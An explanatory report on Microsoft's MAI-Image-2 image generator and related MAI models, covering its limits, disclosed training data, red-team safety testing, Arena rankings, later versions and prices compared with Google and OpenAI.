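Prompts can be up to 32,000 tokens long, or roughly 24,000 English words, which is far more than a description of one picture should need. Microsoft's catalogue lists a context length of 131,072 tokens, but the card and the developer instructions both give 32,000, so the lower figure is safer to plan with.

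MAI-Image-2 produces only still images. GDN Online's *Microsoft takes on rivals with new foundational AI models* wrongly called it "a video-generating model", though the article's first sentence says the three new models generate text, voice and images.

Because the model accepts only text, it can't use a picture as a reference either. A furniture maker can't upload a photograph of a chair and ask to see it in a living room. The maker can only describe the chair, and the one in the generated image will differ in its details. By September 4, Microsoft's instructions for image models listed only successors that accept pictures (Microsoft, 2026).

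Developers had few other controls. Microsoft's June instructions list four settings for a request: the customer's deployment name, the prompt, the width and the height. They don't include a setting for reusing the same starting noise, which many image generators offer so that users can change one word of the prompt and keep most of the composition.

### Where the images came from

When the model debuted in March, The Decoder's *Microsoft's superintelligence team ships MAI-Image-2* reported that Microsoft had shared no technical details or information about training data. However, the model card is dated March 18, and Microsoft's *Data Summary for MAI-Image-2* (2026) is dated March 19. The documents were easy to miss, as even Microsoft's own catalogue still listed the architecture, training data and data summary in May as information that "the provider has not supplied".

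Companies publish such summaries because the European Union's AI Act requires them for general-purpose models. The European Commission's *Explanatory notice and template for the public summary of training content* sets out the form they should take. One aim of the summaries is to help people exercise their rights over their work and personal data, according to *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026).

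Microsoft reports five kinds of source:

| Source | What Microsoft disclosed | What it left out |
|---|---|---|
| Public datasets | Text and images from Wikipedia | The names of the other datasets |
| Images licensed from rights holders | It has commercial agreements | The rights holders and the number of images |
| Other private collections | Pictures of objects, scenes and people, and machine-written captions | The suppliers, whose contracts are confidential |
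| Web crawl | Its Bingbot crawler collected the data from February 2024 to January 2026 | The names of the websites |
| Synthetic data | Machine-written captions and computer-rendered images | The amount, and most of the captioning models |

The form asks only for broad ranges of size. Microsoft ticked "more than 1 billion images" and between 1 billion and 10 trillion tokens of text, all in English. Microsoft gives no breakdown by source, so the share of licensed images is unknown. It says it used no prompts or other data from users of its products.

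MAI-Image-2's newest training data dates from February 2026. The data therefore includes no pictures of a car first shown in April, and the model can only generate a car that fits the description in the prompt.

Microsoft focused especially on people and complex lighting, such as shadows. This matches its marketing, in which Suleyman recommended the model to photographers and designers who need natural light and accurate skin tones.

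A picture is of little use for training without a good description. Web pages often describe their pictures in "alt text", which browsers can read aloud to blind visitors, but this may be as short as "chair" or missing. Microsoft therefore captioned many of the images with vision-language models, which can write descriptions of pictures. The only one it names is OpenAI's GPT-4o, which captioned about 1,000 of the images, or at most one in a million.

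Staff also used 3D software to create pictures of objects with words on them, such as billboards. Image generators often misspell text, and the captions for these rendered pictures are certain to match the words shown.

### Crawling and opting out

The crawled pictures came mostly from image hosts, blogs, social platforms, online shops and regional portals, with a few large social platforms supplying a disproportionate share. The EU's form has a field for the most relevant domain names. Microsoft filled it with this description and a list of country endings, such as .jp and .de, but named no sites.

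Microsoft says it left out pages behind paywalls, sites on a US government list of notorious piracy markets, and sites that had opted out. Site owners can opt out with robots.txt, a file that tells crawlers which parts of a site to avoid, or with tags on individual pages.

These controls belong to whoever runs the website, who is often not the person who made the picture. A photographer who posts work on a large social platform cannot edit that platform's robots.txt file. Opting out also has no effect on a model already trained on the pictures, so a site owner who first heard of MAI-Image-2 at its launch could not opt out of the training that produced it.

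Microsoft stated on the form that the data includes material protected by copyright, trademark or patent, and referred to the section on private collections from third parties. The crawl almost certainly contains copyrighted pictures too, because in most countries copyright covers a photograph as soon as someone takes it.

In July, the AI Accountability Lab (AIAL) at Trinity College Dublin gave Microsoft's summary a C+ for transparency and a D+ for usefulness. The sections on crawling and data processing scored especially low for usefulness, at 40% and 26%. For example, all Microsoft wrote about removing illegal content was that it follows "applicable laws and best practices".

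These grades are fairly typical. The AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) reports that companies mostly got a C for transparency and a C- to D for usefulness. A good grade doesn't mean outsiders can trace the data. The lab gave Microsoft full marks for the usefulness of its section on private collections, even though Microsoft names no supplier there. The form asks for suppliers' names only if they are already public.

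Microsoft has disclosed little more since then. Its *Data Summary for MAI-Image-2.6 / 2.6-Flash* (2026), from September, repeats almost the same text, including the 1,000 captions from GPT-4o, with later dates.

### How clean is the data?

Suleyman told VentureBeat in April that he and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, had discussed building "a clean lineage of models where the data is extremely clean". He said many open-source models, by contrast, had been trained on data used in "inappropriate ways". He also said Microsoft had been "buying up the data that we need".

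VentureBeat suggested that, with many copyright lawsuits under way, businesses might pay for a model whose maker had properly licensed the training data. But Suleyman did not say that Microsoft had licensed all of it. That would have required agreements covering the crawled pictures, and the data summary mentions none.

The documents better support other meanings of "clean". Microsoft says it removed duplicates, watermarked or poor-quality images, and sensitive content, although it publishes no error rates for its filters. It also lists no "model dependencies", which suggests it did not build MAI-Image-2 on top of another company's image model.

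Microsoft says it generated synthetic data with "Microsoft licensed or open-source models". If open-source models wrote some of the captions, MAI-Image-2 was trained partly on the output of the kind of model Suleyman criticized, which would complicate the idea of a clean lineage.

A dispute in June suggests how Microsoft uses the word "licensed". The company said it had trained MAI-Thinking-1, a text model, on "enterprise grade, clean and commercially licensed data". Simon Willison (2026), a software developer and blogger, wondered whether Microsoft had avoided unlicensed web pages, then found in its technical paper that it had crawled about 1.2 trillion pages and kept 794 billion after filtering. It had also used 24.2 billion pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web.

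The Decoder's *Microsoft trained its MAI models on unlicensed web data* concluded that Microsoft was doing what other AI companies do while marketing its data as especially clean. That criticism concerned the text models, but the data for MAI-Image-2 was collected in a similar way, through a large crawl that excluded sites whose owners had opted out. When Suleyman spoke of clean data in April, he probably meant data that Microsoft had filtered and believed it was entitled to use.

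Courts have not settled whether Microsoft is entitled to use the crawled pictures. In a 2024 interview reported by Entrepreneur, Suleyman said the general understanding was that material on the open web was free to use, but he called sites that had asked crawlers to stay away a "gray area". Microsoft left out such sites, so it avoided the cases he considered doubtful. Artists whose work was taken from other sites without their agreement may still object.

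### Safety testing

Microsoft says it wanted to make the model less likely to produce violent, gory or sexual images, even when a user asks for them. It first used classifiers (programs that sort content into categories) to remove sensitive pictures from the training data. A model trained on few gory pictures should be worse at producing gore, but it can still combine harmless elements into something harmful. Microsoft therefore also uses content classifiers in the products that offer the model.

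The Microsoft AI Red Team then attacked the model to find weaknesses, using methods that ranged from plain requests to advanced techniques, and brought in specialists to judge the results. The tests covered eight categories of harm, which Microsoft does not name in the card. Elsewhere in the card, it lists violence, sexual content, public figures and trademarked material as common risks of image generators.

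The team tested the model before and after Microsoft added protections. It reported each weakness to the developers and, after they tried to fix it, tested the updated model. After several rounds, the number of findings had "decreased significantly", and most of the remaining ones took moderate to high effort to reproduce.

Microsoft doesn't report how many attacks the team tried, how many still succeeded at the end, how serious the remaining weaknesses were, or which categories they fell into. Some of the improvement may reflect fixes for the particular attacks the team had already found. An outside group with new methods might have more success, but no such group appears to have published results.

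It is also unclear how far the results apply to Foundry. The red team focused on the safeguards in Microsoft's products, and the card lists only one release, the MAI Playground. Microsoft promised to update its documentation when it opened the model to developers. Suleyman's April announcement described all three models as "rigorously red-teamed" and mentioned built-in guardrails in Foundry, but in May the catalogue page still had no safety evaluation for MAI-Image-2.

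In its June instructions, Microsoft told developers to add protections suited to their own product, because no generative model is immune to hostile prompts. A company building a drawing app for children would therefore have had to run its own tests. Microsoft's *MAI-Image-2.6 / MAI-Image-2.6-Flash Model Card* (2026) describes the successor's safety performance as "broadly consistent with the prior model version", again without figures.

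## How good are MAI-Image-2's pictures?

Around the time MAI-Image-2 launched, people in blind comparisons on the website Arena preferred its pictures to those of Microsoft's first image model about 64% of the time. They liked pictures from the best Google and OpenAI models more. Microsoft cited Arena when it called MAI-Image-2 a top-three model family.

### From choices to ratings

A visitor to Arena types a description of a picture and sees the results from two unnamed models. The visitor picks the better picture, calls a tie or rejects both. By November 29, 2026, Arena (2026) had counted 953,510 votes on prompts in its art category alone.

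Arena turns the votes into Elo ratings, a scoring system from chess. CodeSOTA's *AI Image Generation Arena* (2025), which reproduces the ranking, describes the simplest version. Every model starts at 1,000 points, and after each vote the winner takes points from the loser. An upset earns more points than an expected win. If at most 10 points can change hands, a model with a 64% chance of winning gains 3.6 points for a win and loses 6.4 for a defeat.

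A second copy, DataLearner's *Text-to-Image Arena 文生图模型排行榜*, names the Bradley–Terry model instead. This is a statistical method that takes all the votes together and finds the ratings that make them most probable, so the order of the votes doesn't matter. Both methods use the same formula for the share of comparisons a model should win:

expected share = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

Here d is the model's rating minus its opponent's. Two models with equal ratings should each win half the time. A 100-point lead means winning 64% of comparisons, and a 400-point lead means winning 91%.

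The formula also lets Arena compare models that have rarely been matched directly. If one model is 100 points ahead of a second, which is 100 points ahead of a third, the first should beat the third 76% of the time. This assumes that a single number can describe how good a model is. The assumption doesn't work well for a model that makes superb photographs but poor cartoons, which is one reason to look at the categories separately.

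### Where the model improved

Microsoft's model card lists an overall rating of 1190 ± 8 for MAI-Image-2 and 1093 ± 4 for MAI-Image-1. With a 97-point lead, the newer model's expected share of wins in head-to-head comparisons with the older one is 1 / (1 + 10^(−97/400)), or about 64%. Allowing for both margins of error, the share is between 62% and 65%.

The card attributes these ratings to "human raters" without naming Arena. They are almost certainly Arena's, because CodeSOTA's copy of Arena's ratings lists the two models at 1189 ± 8 and 1093 ± 4. That copy is labelled 2025 but includes MAI-Image-2, so it must date from March 2026 or later.

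| Category | MAI-Image-2 | MAI-Image-1 | Gain | Expected share for MAI-Image-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text rendering | 1186 ± 12 | 1069 ± 5 | 117 | 66% |
| Portraits | 1201 ± 17 | 1095 ± 6 | 106 | 65% |
| Products, branding and commercial design | 1191 ± 11 | 1085 ± 5 | 106 | 65% |
| Photorealistic and cinematic | 1201 ± 12 | 1104 ± 5 | 97 | 64% |
| 3D imaging and modelling | 1184 ± 22 | 1096 ± 8 | 88 | 62% |
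| Art | 1191 ± 18 | 1104 ± 7 | 87 | 62% |
| Cartoon, anime and fantasy | 1186 ± 14 | 1100 ± 5 | 86 | 62% |

The largest gain was in text rendering, which covers pictures with words in them, such as posters and labels. This had been the older model's weak point, rated 24 points below its overall score. MAI-Image-2's text rating is only 4 points below its overall score.

Microsoft says photorealism is a particular strength of MAI-Image-2, but the ratings in the table only weakly support this. The model's photorealism rating is 11 points above its overall rating, a difference within the margins of error, and MAI-Image-1 had the same 11-point gap. The new model makes better photorealistic images than the old one, but its photorealism rating rose no more than its overall rating.

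### Third family, fifth model

The third place that Microsoft AI advertised at launch came from a ranking of model families. Among the 51 individual models in CodeSOTA's copy, MAI-Image-2 was fifth:

| Position | Model | Developer | Rating | Expected share for MAI-Image-2 against it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gemini 3.1 Flash Image (Nano Banana 2) | Google | 1266 | 39% |
| 2 | GPT-Image-1.5, high fidelity | OpenAI | 1244 | 42% |
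| 3 | Gemini 3 Pro Image (Nano Banana Pro), 2K version | Google | 1235 | 43% |
| 4 | Gemini 3 Pro Image (Nano Banana Pro) | Google | 1232 | 44% |
| 5 | MAI-Image-2 | Microsoft | 1189 | |
| 6 | Reve 1.5 | Reve | 1177 | 52% |

Three of the four models above MAI-Image-2 are Google's. Neowin's *Microsoft's MAI-Image-2 cracks the top 3, challenging Google and OpenAI* (2026) reported that MAI-Image-2 trailed only the first two in this table, which is correct only if Google's three models count as one entry.

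The Decoder's *Microsoft's superintelligence team ships MAI-Image-2, a text-to-image generator* placed the model behind Google and OpenAI by "a significant margin". Even so, a user comparing MAI-Image-2 with Google's best model would still have preferred Microsoft's picture about two times in five. For someone who needs a single illustration, the wording of the prompt could easily matter more than which of the two models they use.

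MAI-Image-2 soon fell further behind the leader. In April, OpenAI's GPT-Image-2 entered the ranking with a rating of 1512, according to Arena's *GPT-Image-2 ranks #1 Text-to-Image, scoring 1512*. It was 242 points above the next model, enough to win four comparisons in five. By about June, DataLearner's copy of the ranking listed GPT-Image-2 at 1388, with a lead of 117 points. That entry is for the model's "medium" setting, so the first score may have come from a different setting or from too few votes to be stable. Even the 117-point lead was larger than the gap between MAI-Image-2 and the leader in March.

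### What the votes leave out

An Arena vote records which of two pictures somebody preferred, even if both are poor. Microsoft later published a chart of one of its models' wins and losses on Arena that left out matches in which voters had rejected both pictures. That is reasonable for comparing models, but it removes the cases a customer would need to judge how often the results are unusable.

Voters also have little reason to check facts. One of Microsoft's launch samples is a horse show poster with a rider in mid-jump and, according to Microsoft's description, the words "Jumping International CSI 8*". The letters are legible, but international show jumping events are rated only up to five stars. Microsoft doesn't give the prompt, so the mistake may have been in the request. A voter who liked the horse would probably choose the poster anyway. The same problem would be more serious in a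 neat medical diagram with labels on the wrong organs.

The ratings in the model card also cover only pictures made from text. They don't reflect MAI-Image-2's inability to edit photographs or its limit of about one million pixels, either of which could make it unsuitable for a designer. They don't show whether the model can draw the same character in more than one picture, which a children's book illustrator would need.

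Press coverage at launch relied on the same Arena ranking. Windows Central's *Microsoft’s latest AI image generator aims for accuracy over hype* judged the model "not top-tier just yet" and found it "a bit funny" that Microsoft was advertising a position below Google and OpenAI. The article cautiously called the pictures realistic. It described no test of its own, so its verdict is an interpretation of Arena's results and adds no separate evidence.

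### Twice as fast as what?

Suleyman said in April that pictures arrived at least twice as fast in Foundry and Copilot, based on requests from real users. SiliconANGLE's guess that he was comparing the speed with that of the previous image generator is doubtful, because he also said that quality had stayed similar. Voters clearly preferred MAI-Image-2 to MAI-Image-1, so if that were the comparison, Microsoft would have had good reason to advertise better quality too.

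He may instead have been comparing MAI-Image-2 with an earlier version of itself. The model had been public for two weeks, and Microsoft could have made it faster in that time without visibly changing the pictures. This reading fits the wording better, although Microsoft has not confirmed it.

Under either reading, the claim gives no time in seconds. Production traffic is also a poor measure of a model's speed, because the average wait falls when users ask for smaller pictures or the servers are less busy, even if the model is no faster. A fair test would send the same prompts at the same picture size to both versions. Neowin notes that Microsoft had already called MAI-Image-1 significantly faster than other large image generators, so speed had been part of the company's sales pitch since October 2025.

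In September, Microsoft made a more specific claim about a successor, MAI-Image-2.6-Flash. Microsoft AI's *Pushing the quality-cost frontier with MAI Image 2.6* (2026) says the model generates images 2.8 times faster than OpenAI's GPT-Image-2 at its medium setting. Customers can at least repeat this speed test, because Microsoft names the competitor and the setting. The company also claims "72% greater efficiency" but doesn't explain what it measured.

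### From MAI-Image-2 to MAI-Image-2.7

Microsoft soon added MAI-Image-2-Efficient, a cheaper version it advertised as having "flagship quality". It later made larger changes and moved up Arena's ranking even as its competitors released better models.

| Model | Date in 2026 | Main additions | Text-to-image rank | Editing rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAI-Image-2 | March 19 | Better text and photographs | Fifth on Arena | Cannot edit |
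| MAI-Image-2.5 | June 2 | Editing | Third on Arena | Second on Arena |
| MAI-Image-2.5-Pro | July 23 | More accurate text | Seventh on Artificial Analysis in August | First on Artificial Analysis in August |
| MAI-Image-2.6 | August 10 | Several reference pictures, web searches, flexible shapes | Second on Arena | First on Artificial Analysis in September |
| MAI-Image-2.7 | November 17 | Transparent backgrounds, more stable edits | Fourth in Arena's art category | First on Artificial Analysis |

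Artificial Analysis runs its own rankings from separate votes, so its ratings are not on the same scale as Arena's.

Microsoft first announced MAI-Image-2.5 in late May. Microsoft AI's *MAI-Image-2.5 launches at No. 3 on Arena* (2026) emphasized sharper lettering and better product pictures. This time, third place meant third among individual models. DataLearner's copy of the Arena rankings lists a preview of the model at 1254, behind Nano Banana 2 at 1271 and GPT-Image-2 at 1388. The Decoder's *Microsoft's MAI-Image-2.5 pulls even with Google's Nano Banana 2 on benchmarks* described it as level with Google's model but clearly behind OpenAI's. The ratings support both judgments, since Microsoft's model should win 48% of comparisons with Google's and 32% with OpenAI's.

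Editing was the bigger change for customers. Microsoft AI's *MAI Image 2.5 launches at No. 2 for image editing on Arena* says the model can replace an object, change the words on a sign or remove motion blur without changing the rest of the picture. It can also keep a face recognizable when the pose or expression changes. Microsoft put the model into PowerPoint and began adding it to OneDrive, its file-storage service, for retouching photos.

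A model's debut ranking can be a poor guide to its later position, as MAI-Image-2.5-Pro shows. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Microsoft MAI-Image-2.5-Pro hits No. 1 in image editing* (2026) reported that it entered Artificial Analysis' editing ranking in first place in August. A later snapshot of Artificial Analysis' *Image Editing Leaderboard* has it ninth with 1107 points, slightly behind the ordinary MAI-Image-2.5 at 1113. New competitors explain only part of the fall, because several of the models above it were older. More votes or a change in the test must also have moved the ratings.

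Microsoft AI's *MAI-Image-2.6 launches at No. 2 on Arena* (2026) reports a 79-point gain over MAI-Image-2.5, equivalent to winning 61% of direct comparisons. Text rendering again improved most, by 91 points. MAI-Image-2.6 scored 1336, 45 points behind GPT-Image-2, according to 0dev's *Microsoft AI's MAI-Image-2.6 Debuts at #2*. By then, MAI-Image-2.5 had fallen from third to tenth in just over two months.

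MAI-Image-2.6, which became available to developers in September, removed several of MAI-Image-2's limits. A furniture maker could now combine a photograph of a chair with one of a living room. The model could choose a suitable picture shape and work at up to "1.5K", or roughly 1,500 pixels. It could also search the web, which helps with subjects newer than its training data.

Microsoft presented MAI-Image-2.6-Flash as a faster version with the same level of quality. Artificial Analysis' votes mostly support this for editing, where the larger model leads by only 10 points. For pictures made from text, it leads by 43 points in Artificial Analysis' *Text to Image Leaderboard*, so people would choose the larger model's picture about 56% of the time.

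In September, OpenAI released two GPT Image 2.5 models, Sunburst and Flare, which pushed MAI-Image-2.6 down to third in Artificial Analysis' editing ranking. MAI-Image-2.6 was fifth in text-to-image in a snapshot from after their release, just behind xAI's Grok Imagine Image 2.0.

### Where the newest model stands

Microsoft previewed MAI-Image-2.7 on October 27 as an editing model only. 凤凰网's *微软MAI-Image-2.7-Preview发布，图像编辑AI全球第二* (2026) reported that it ranked second for editing on Artificial Analysis, with 1193 points. Its widest lead over the next-best model was 24 points, in changes of scene and style, which corresponds to being chosen over that model about 53% of the time.

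The full release, which followed on November 17, can also generate pictures from text. It can change an object's colour, material or position while keeping the rest of the picture stable through several rounds of edits. It can make pictures with transparent backgrounds, so a designer can place a logo on a page without cutting it out first. A new workspace, Canvas, runs on the Flash version and accepts a rough sketch as a starting point.

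Microsoft AI's *MAI Image 2.7* claims first place for editing on Artificial Analysis at launch and a gain of 65 points over MAI-Image-2.6. 杨 (2026), in *微软 MAI Image 2.7 登场*, gives the model 1215 points, four more than OpenAI's GPT Image 2.6 Sunburst at its maximum setting. A four-point lead corresponds to winning 50.6% of comparisons, and the ranking's margins of error had earlier been about eight points either way, so "joint first" would be a fairer description.

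OpenAI is still ahead in generating images from text. On November 29, MAI-Image-2.7 was fourth in Arena's art category with 1376 points, behind three OpenAI models, the best of which had 1422. On November 21, it was also fourth for 3D images, behind the same three models (Arena, 2026). In both categories, it should win about 43% of comparisons with the leader. It could do better or worse in other categories, such as portraits or text rendering.

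The art score is also based on less than two weeks of votes, since Releasebot's *Arena AI Release Notes* (2026) lists the model as joining the ranking on November 17. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026), the image ratings have included comparisons from sessions with AI agents since October 26, so small differences between August and November scores may not be due to the models alone.

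That can't explain such a large change in Microsoft's position relative to Google. In March, Google's best model was expected to beat MAI-Image-2 61% of the time. In the November art ranking, Google's best model, Nano Banana 2.1, was thirteenth with 1274 points, and MAI-Image-2.7 was expected to beat it 64% of the time. Microsoft had moved up to second place in art, counting by model family as it did in March. MAI-Image-2 had dropped to 31st of the 88 models in that ranking, and MAI-Image-1 to 62nd.

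## Were the models cheaper than those of Google, OpenAI and others?

Microsoft's models were not generally cheaper. When Microsoft opened them to developers in April 2026, MAI-Transcribe-1 cost the same per hour as OpenAI's main transcription model, and Google sold a cheaper option for each of the three tasks. Microsoft's offer was strongest in image generation, because the Google models that ranked above MAI-Image-2 cost about two to four times as much.

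Prices started at $0.36 per hour of audio for MAI-Transcribe-1 and $22 per million characters of text for MAI-Voice-1. MAI-Image-2 cost $5 per million tokens in the prompt and $33 per million tokens in the generated image.

### Three claims about price

Microsoft described these prices in three ways, and a figure that contradicts one claim may leave the others standing.

In a heading, Suleyman called the models "cheaper than our competitors". One competitor with an equal or lower price is enough to contradict that.

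He told VentureBeat that they would be "the cheapest of any of the hyperscalers", meaning the largest cloud providers, and named Amazon and Google. The claim therefore covers Google's prices but not those of OpenAI or start-ups. VentureBeat accepted it and described the models as "priced below every major cloud competitor".

The third claim, the best price-performance of any large cloud provider, applied only to MAI-Transcribe-1. His claim of "competitive price-to-performance" for MAI-Image-2 is too vague to test, and he said only that MAI-Voice-1 was affordable.

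### 1,000 hours of meetings

A company would have paid Microsoft $360 to transcribe 1,000 hours of recorded meetings. Artificial Analysis listed the same rate on launch day as $6 per 1,000 minutes.

OpenAI charged the same for transcription. Three days before the launch, the price tracker *सार्वजनिक LLM API मूल्य* listed OpenAI's own estimate for gpt-4o-transcribe as $0.006 per minute, or $0.36 per hour. Metronome, a billing software company, gave the same rate for OpenAI's older Whisper service.

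| Service | Price per hour | 1,000 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Google Speech-to-Text, standard | $0.96 | $960 |
| Microsoft MAI-Transcribe-1 | $0.36 | $360 |
| OpenAI gpt-4o-transcribe | $0.36 | $360 |
| Google Gemini 3.1 Pro | About $0.33, plus reasoning | About $330, plus reasoning |
| OpenAI gpt-4o-mini-transcribe | $0.18 | $180 |
| Google Speech-to-Text, within 24 hours | $0.18 | $180 |
| Google Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | About $0.065 | About $65 |

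Some of these prices date from after the launch. The price for OpenAI's smaller model comes from a later OpenAI price list. That list still has the larger model at $0.006 per minute, so the smaller model's price probably had not changed since April either. CostBench gave Google's standard rate in May. It also warned that Google bills each channel separately, so an hour of stereo audio costs $1.92.

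The 24-hour rate is from Google Cloud's *Speech-to-Text pricing* as it stood in August. When Google Cloud introduced this option, called Dynamic Batch, it set the discount at 75%. That would make the price $0.24 per hour, still a third less than Microsoft's. Dynamic Batch can take up to a day, though, whereas MAI-Transcribe-1 needed less than a minute to process an hour of audio.

The two Gemini models are general-purpose systems that accept audio. Google charges for them by the token, so their hourly cost has to be estimated. On March 26, Google quoted the price of live audio both per token and per minute, which implies 25 to 28 tokens per second. If recordings use tokens at the same rate, an hour of audio comes to 90,000 to 100,000 tokens. Flash-Lite cost $0.50 per million audio tokens, or about 5 cents for the hour. The transcript adds about 12,000 tokens at $1.50 per million, or 2 cents.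 Even if the audio used twice as many tokens, the total would be about a third of Microsoft's price.

MAI-Transcribe-1 was not cheaper than all its competitors, nor was it the cheapest from a hyperscaler. Suleyman's statement about hyperscalers is true of Google only if the comparison is with Google's standard transcription service. Amazon's price doesn't change this, because one cheaper hyperscaler is enough to refute the claim.

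The claim about price-performance is more plausible. In Artificial Analysis' English test, Flash-Lite made about four more errors per thousand words than MAI-Transcribe-1. An hour of speech at 150 words per minute contains 9,000 words, so for about 30 cents more, Microsoft's customers got about 36 fewer errors. The extra cost is less than a cent per error avoided, which is a bargain if an employee would otherwise have to correct the errors, but a waste of money if the company only wants to search the transcripts for a product name.

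Gemini 3.1 Pro was very slightly more accurate than MAI-Transcribe-1 in the same test, and its basic cost was about the same. Google also bills $12 per million tokens for the model's reasoning before it answers, and Artificial Analysis tested it on a high reasoning setting. But Google halved its prices for customers who submitted work in batches. Either company could therefore have offered the better deal for English, depending on how much reasoning the model did and whether the customer used batches.

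### A ten-hour audiobook

MAI-Voice-1 would have read a book of 500,000 characters, or a little over ten hours of speech, for $11.

Magic Hour's *Text to Speech Model Leaderboard* (2026) listed competitors' prices on April 7, five days after the launch. The table below combines those prices with an estimate for Gemini 2.5 Flash TTS based on Google's March price list.

| Model | Price per million characters | The audiobook |
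|---|---|---|
| ElevenLabs v3 | $206 | $103 |
| ElevenLabs Flash v2.5 | $103 | $51.50 |
| Amazon Polly Generative | $30 | $15 |
| Google Chirp 3: HD | $30 | $15 |
| OpenAI TTS-1 HD | $30 | $15 |
| Microsoft MAI-Voice-1 | $22 | $11 |
| Google Gemini 2.5 Flash TTS | About $19 | About $9.40 |
| OpenAI TTS-1 | $15 | $7.50 |
| Microsoft Azure Neural | $15 | $7.50 |
| Inworld TTS 1.5 Max | $10 | $5 |
| Kokoro 82M | $0.70 | $0.35 |

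MAI-Voice-1 was far cheaper than ElevenLabs and about a quarter cheaper than the Amazon model in the table. But OpenAI, Inworld and Kokoro were all cheaper still, so the claim "cheaper than our competitors" is false for speech as well. MAI-Voice-1 also cost nearly 50% more than Microsoft's older Azure Neural voices.

The comparison with Google depended on how fast the voice read, because Microsoft charged by the character and Google charged by the length of the audio, at about 90 cents per hour for Gemini 2.5 Flash TTS. Microsoft would have been cheaper if the book took more than about 12 hours to read aloud. Google also offered a half-price batch rate, which would have brought the ten-hour version to under $5, and limited free use in exchange for permission to use customers' content to improve its products.

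Without an independent quality score for MAI-Voice-1, nobody outside Microsoft can say whether it was good value at $22. Any claim that it was is hard to square with Inworld TTS 1.5 Max, which ranked first in Artificial Analysis' listening tests in Magic Hour's snapshot and cost less than half as much. However, Inworld is not a hyperscaler, and its low price may not have lasted. In June, Artificial Analysis' *Fun-Realtime-TTS* (2026) listed "Inworld Realtime TTS 1.5 Max", apparently the same model, at $35 per million characters.

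The June article also put Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash TTS at $18.30 per million characters, below Microsoft's launch price. That model was not yet on sale when Microsoft released its models. *Gemini 3.1 Flash TTS* (Meshram and Gubin, 2026) introduced it on April 15, and Google's March price list does not include it.

Google's model may not have been cheaper for ordinary use either. DataNorth's *Google Launches Gemini 3.1 Flash TTS* (2026) lists a price of $20 per million audio tokens, or $10 for batch processing. At 25 tokens per second and 800 characters per minute, a million characters would cost about $38 at the normal rate and $19 in batches. Artificial Analysis' figure is close to the batch price, although its article doesn't mention batches. A telephone assistant has to reply immediately, so it can't use batch processing, and running one might have cost considerably more with Google than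 with Microsoft.

### 1,000 pictures

To work out the price of an image, a customer needs to know how many tokens it uses. Microsoft's main instructions don't give a token count. Ganguly's *Generate Images with MAI-Image-2 and MAI-Image-2e*, a collection of code samples for Foundry, estimates that a 1,024-by-1,024-pixel image uses 1,056 tokens and tells readers to check Azure's price page for the exact number.

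An outside price supports the estimate. CloudPrice's *MAI Image 2e* lists the cheaper version of the model at $0.020 per picture, which buys about 1,024 tokens at that version's token price. That would be one token for every block of 32 by 32 pixels.

At 1,056 tokens each, 1,000 pictures cost $34.85. Prompts of 75 tokens each add only 38 cents, for a total of about $35, so shortening them would save little.

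Token prices alone can mislead. Google charged $30 per million tokens for pictures from Gemini 2.5 Flash Image, less than Microsoft's $33. But each picture used 1,290 tokens, so it cost more than one from MAI-Image-2. The fair comparison is the price of a finished picture of about one million pixels:

| Model | 1,000 pictures | 1,000 pictures in a batch |
|---|---|---|
| Google Gemini 3 Pro Image | $134 | $67 |
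| Google Gemini 3.1 Flash Image | $67 | $34 |
| Google Imagen 4 Standard | $40 | No batch price listed |
| OpenAI DALL-E 3 | $40 | No batch price listed |
| Google Gemini 2.5 Flash Image | $39 | $19.50 |
| Microsoft MAI-Image-2 | About $35 | No batch price listed |
| Google Imagen 4 Fast | $20 | No batch price listed |

Imagen 4 Fast contradicts both of the simpler claims, since it cost about 40% less than MAI-Image-2 and Google is a hyperscaler.

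Microsoft had a good case on price-performance. Gemini 3.1 Flash Image, which led Arena's ranking around the time of the launch, cost almost twice as much per picture, and people preferred its pictures to Microsoft's about 61% of the time. For a shop illustrating thousands of product pages, Microsoft's lower price could easily matter more than that difference. But a shop that could wait for batch processing could get Google's better-rated pictures for about the same $35.

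OpenAI's strongest models are harder to compare. DALL-E 3, which dates from 2023, was no longer one of them. On April 21, Microsoft (2026) listed OpenAI's new GPT-Image-2 in Foundry at $30 per million image tokens, 9% below the rate for MAI-Image-2. But the two models may use very different numbers of tokens per image, so the lower rate doesn't establish which was cheaper per image.

### Half the GPU cost of what?

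Microsoft's Moneypenny said MAI-Transcribe-1's GPU cost was "approximately 50% lower" than that of "leading alternatives". Suleyman told VentureBeat that the company could deliver the model with "half the GPUs of the state-of-the-art competition".

Neither named a competitor or described a test. Moneypenny's footnote to the claim covers only the model's accuracy on FLEURS. It is unclear whether Microsoft halved the number of GPUs, the GPU time needed for an hour of audio, or the money it pays for that time. Using half as many GPUs would not save money if each one cost twice as much.

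Microsoft can properly measure running costs only for models it can run itself. Anyone can download OpenAI's Whisper-large-v3, and Microsoft runs OpenAI's transcription models in Azure. ElevenLabs and Google don't publish their costs, so Microsoft would have had to guess at them, and Google runs much of its AI on chips it designed itself. The "leading alternatives" were therefore probably OpenAI's models. If Whisper-large-v3 was the main one, Microsoft was comparing against a model from 2023.

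Microsoft gave much better evidence for its next efficiency claim. Microsoft AI's *MAI-Image-2-Efficient* (2026) claims that the new model is four times as efficient as MAI-Image-2. A footnote gives the GPU type (Nvidia's H100), the picture size and the test date, and states that both models had to meet the same speed targets. Outsiders can't repeat the test, because customers don't get copies of either model, but they can tell what Microsoft measured.

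Moneypenny wrote that the lower GPU cost of MAI-Transcribe-1 "translates directly" into more predictable and scalable pricing. A lower GPU cost doesn't necessarily mean a lower price. Suppose a rival spends 10 cents on GPUs to transcribe an hour of audio and Microsoft spends 5. If both charge 36 cents, the customer saves nothing and Microsoft keeps the extra 5 cents. Microsoft's price equaled OpenAI's at launch, which is consistent with this. Microsoft also saves money whenever Copilot or Teams uses the model, whatever outside developers pay.

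Microsoft charged $19.50 per million image tokens for MAI-Image-2-Efficient, often shortened to MAI-Image-2e, down 41% from $33. That is a substantial discount, but passing on a fourfold efficiency gain in full would have cut the price by 75%, to $8.25.

Ganguly's cost calculator for developers mistakenly treats "4× more efficient" as a price cut of about 75%. It estimates that 100,000 images would cost $871, but at the real price they would cost about $2,059.

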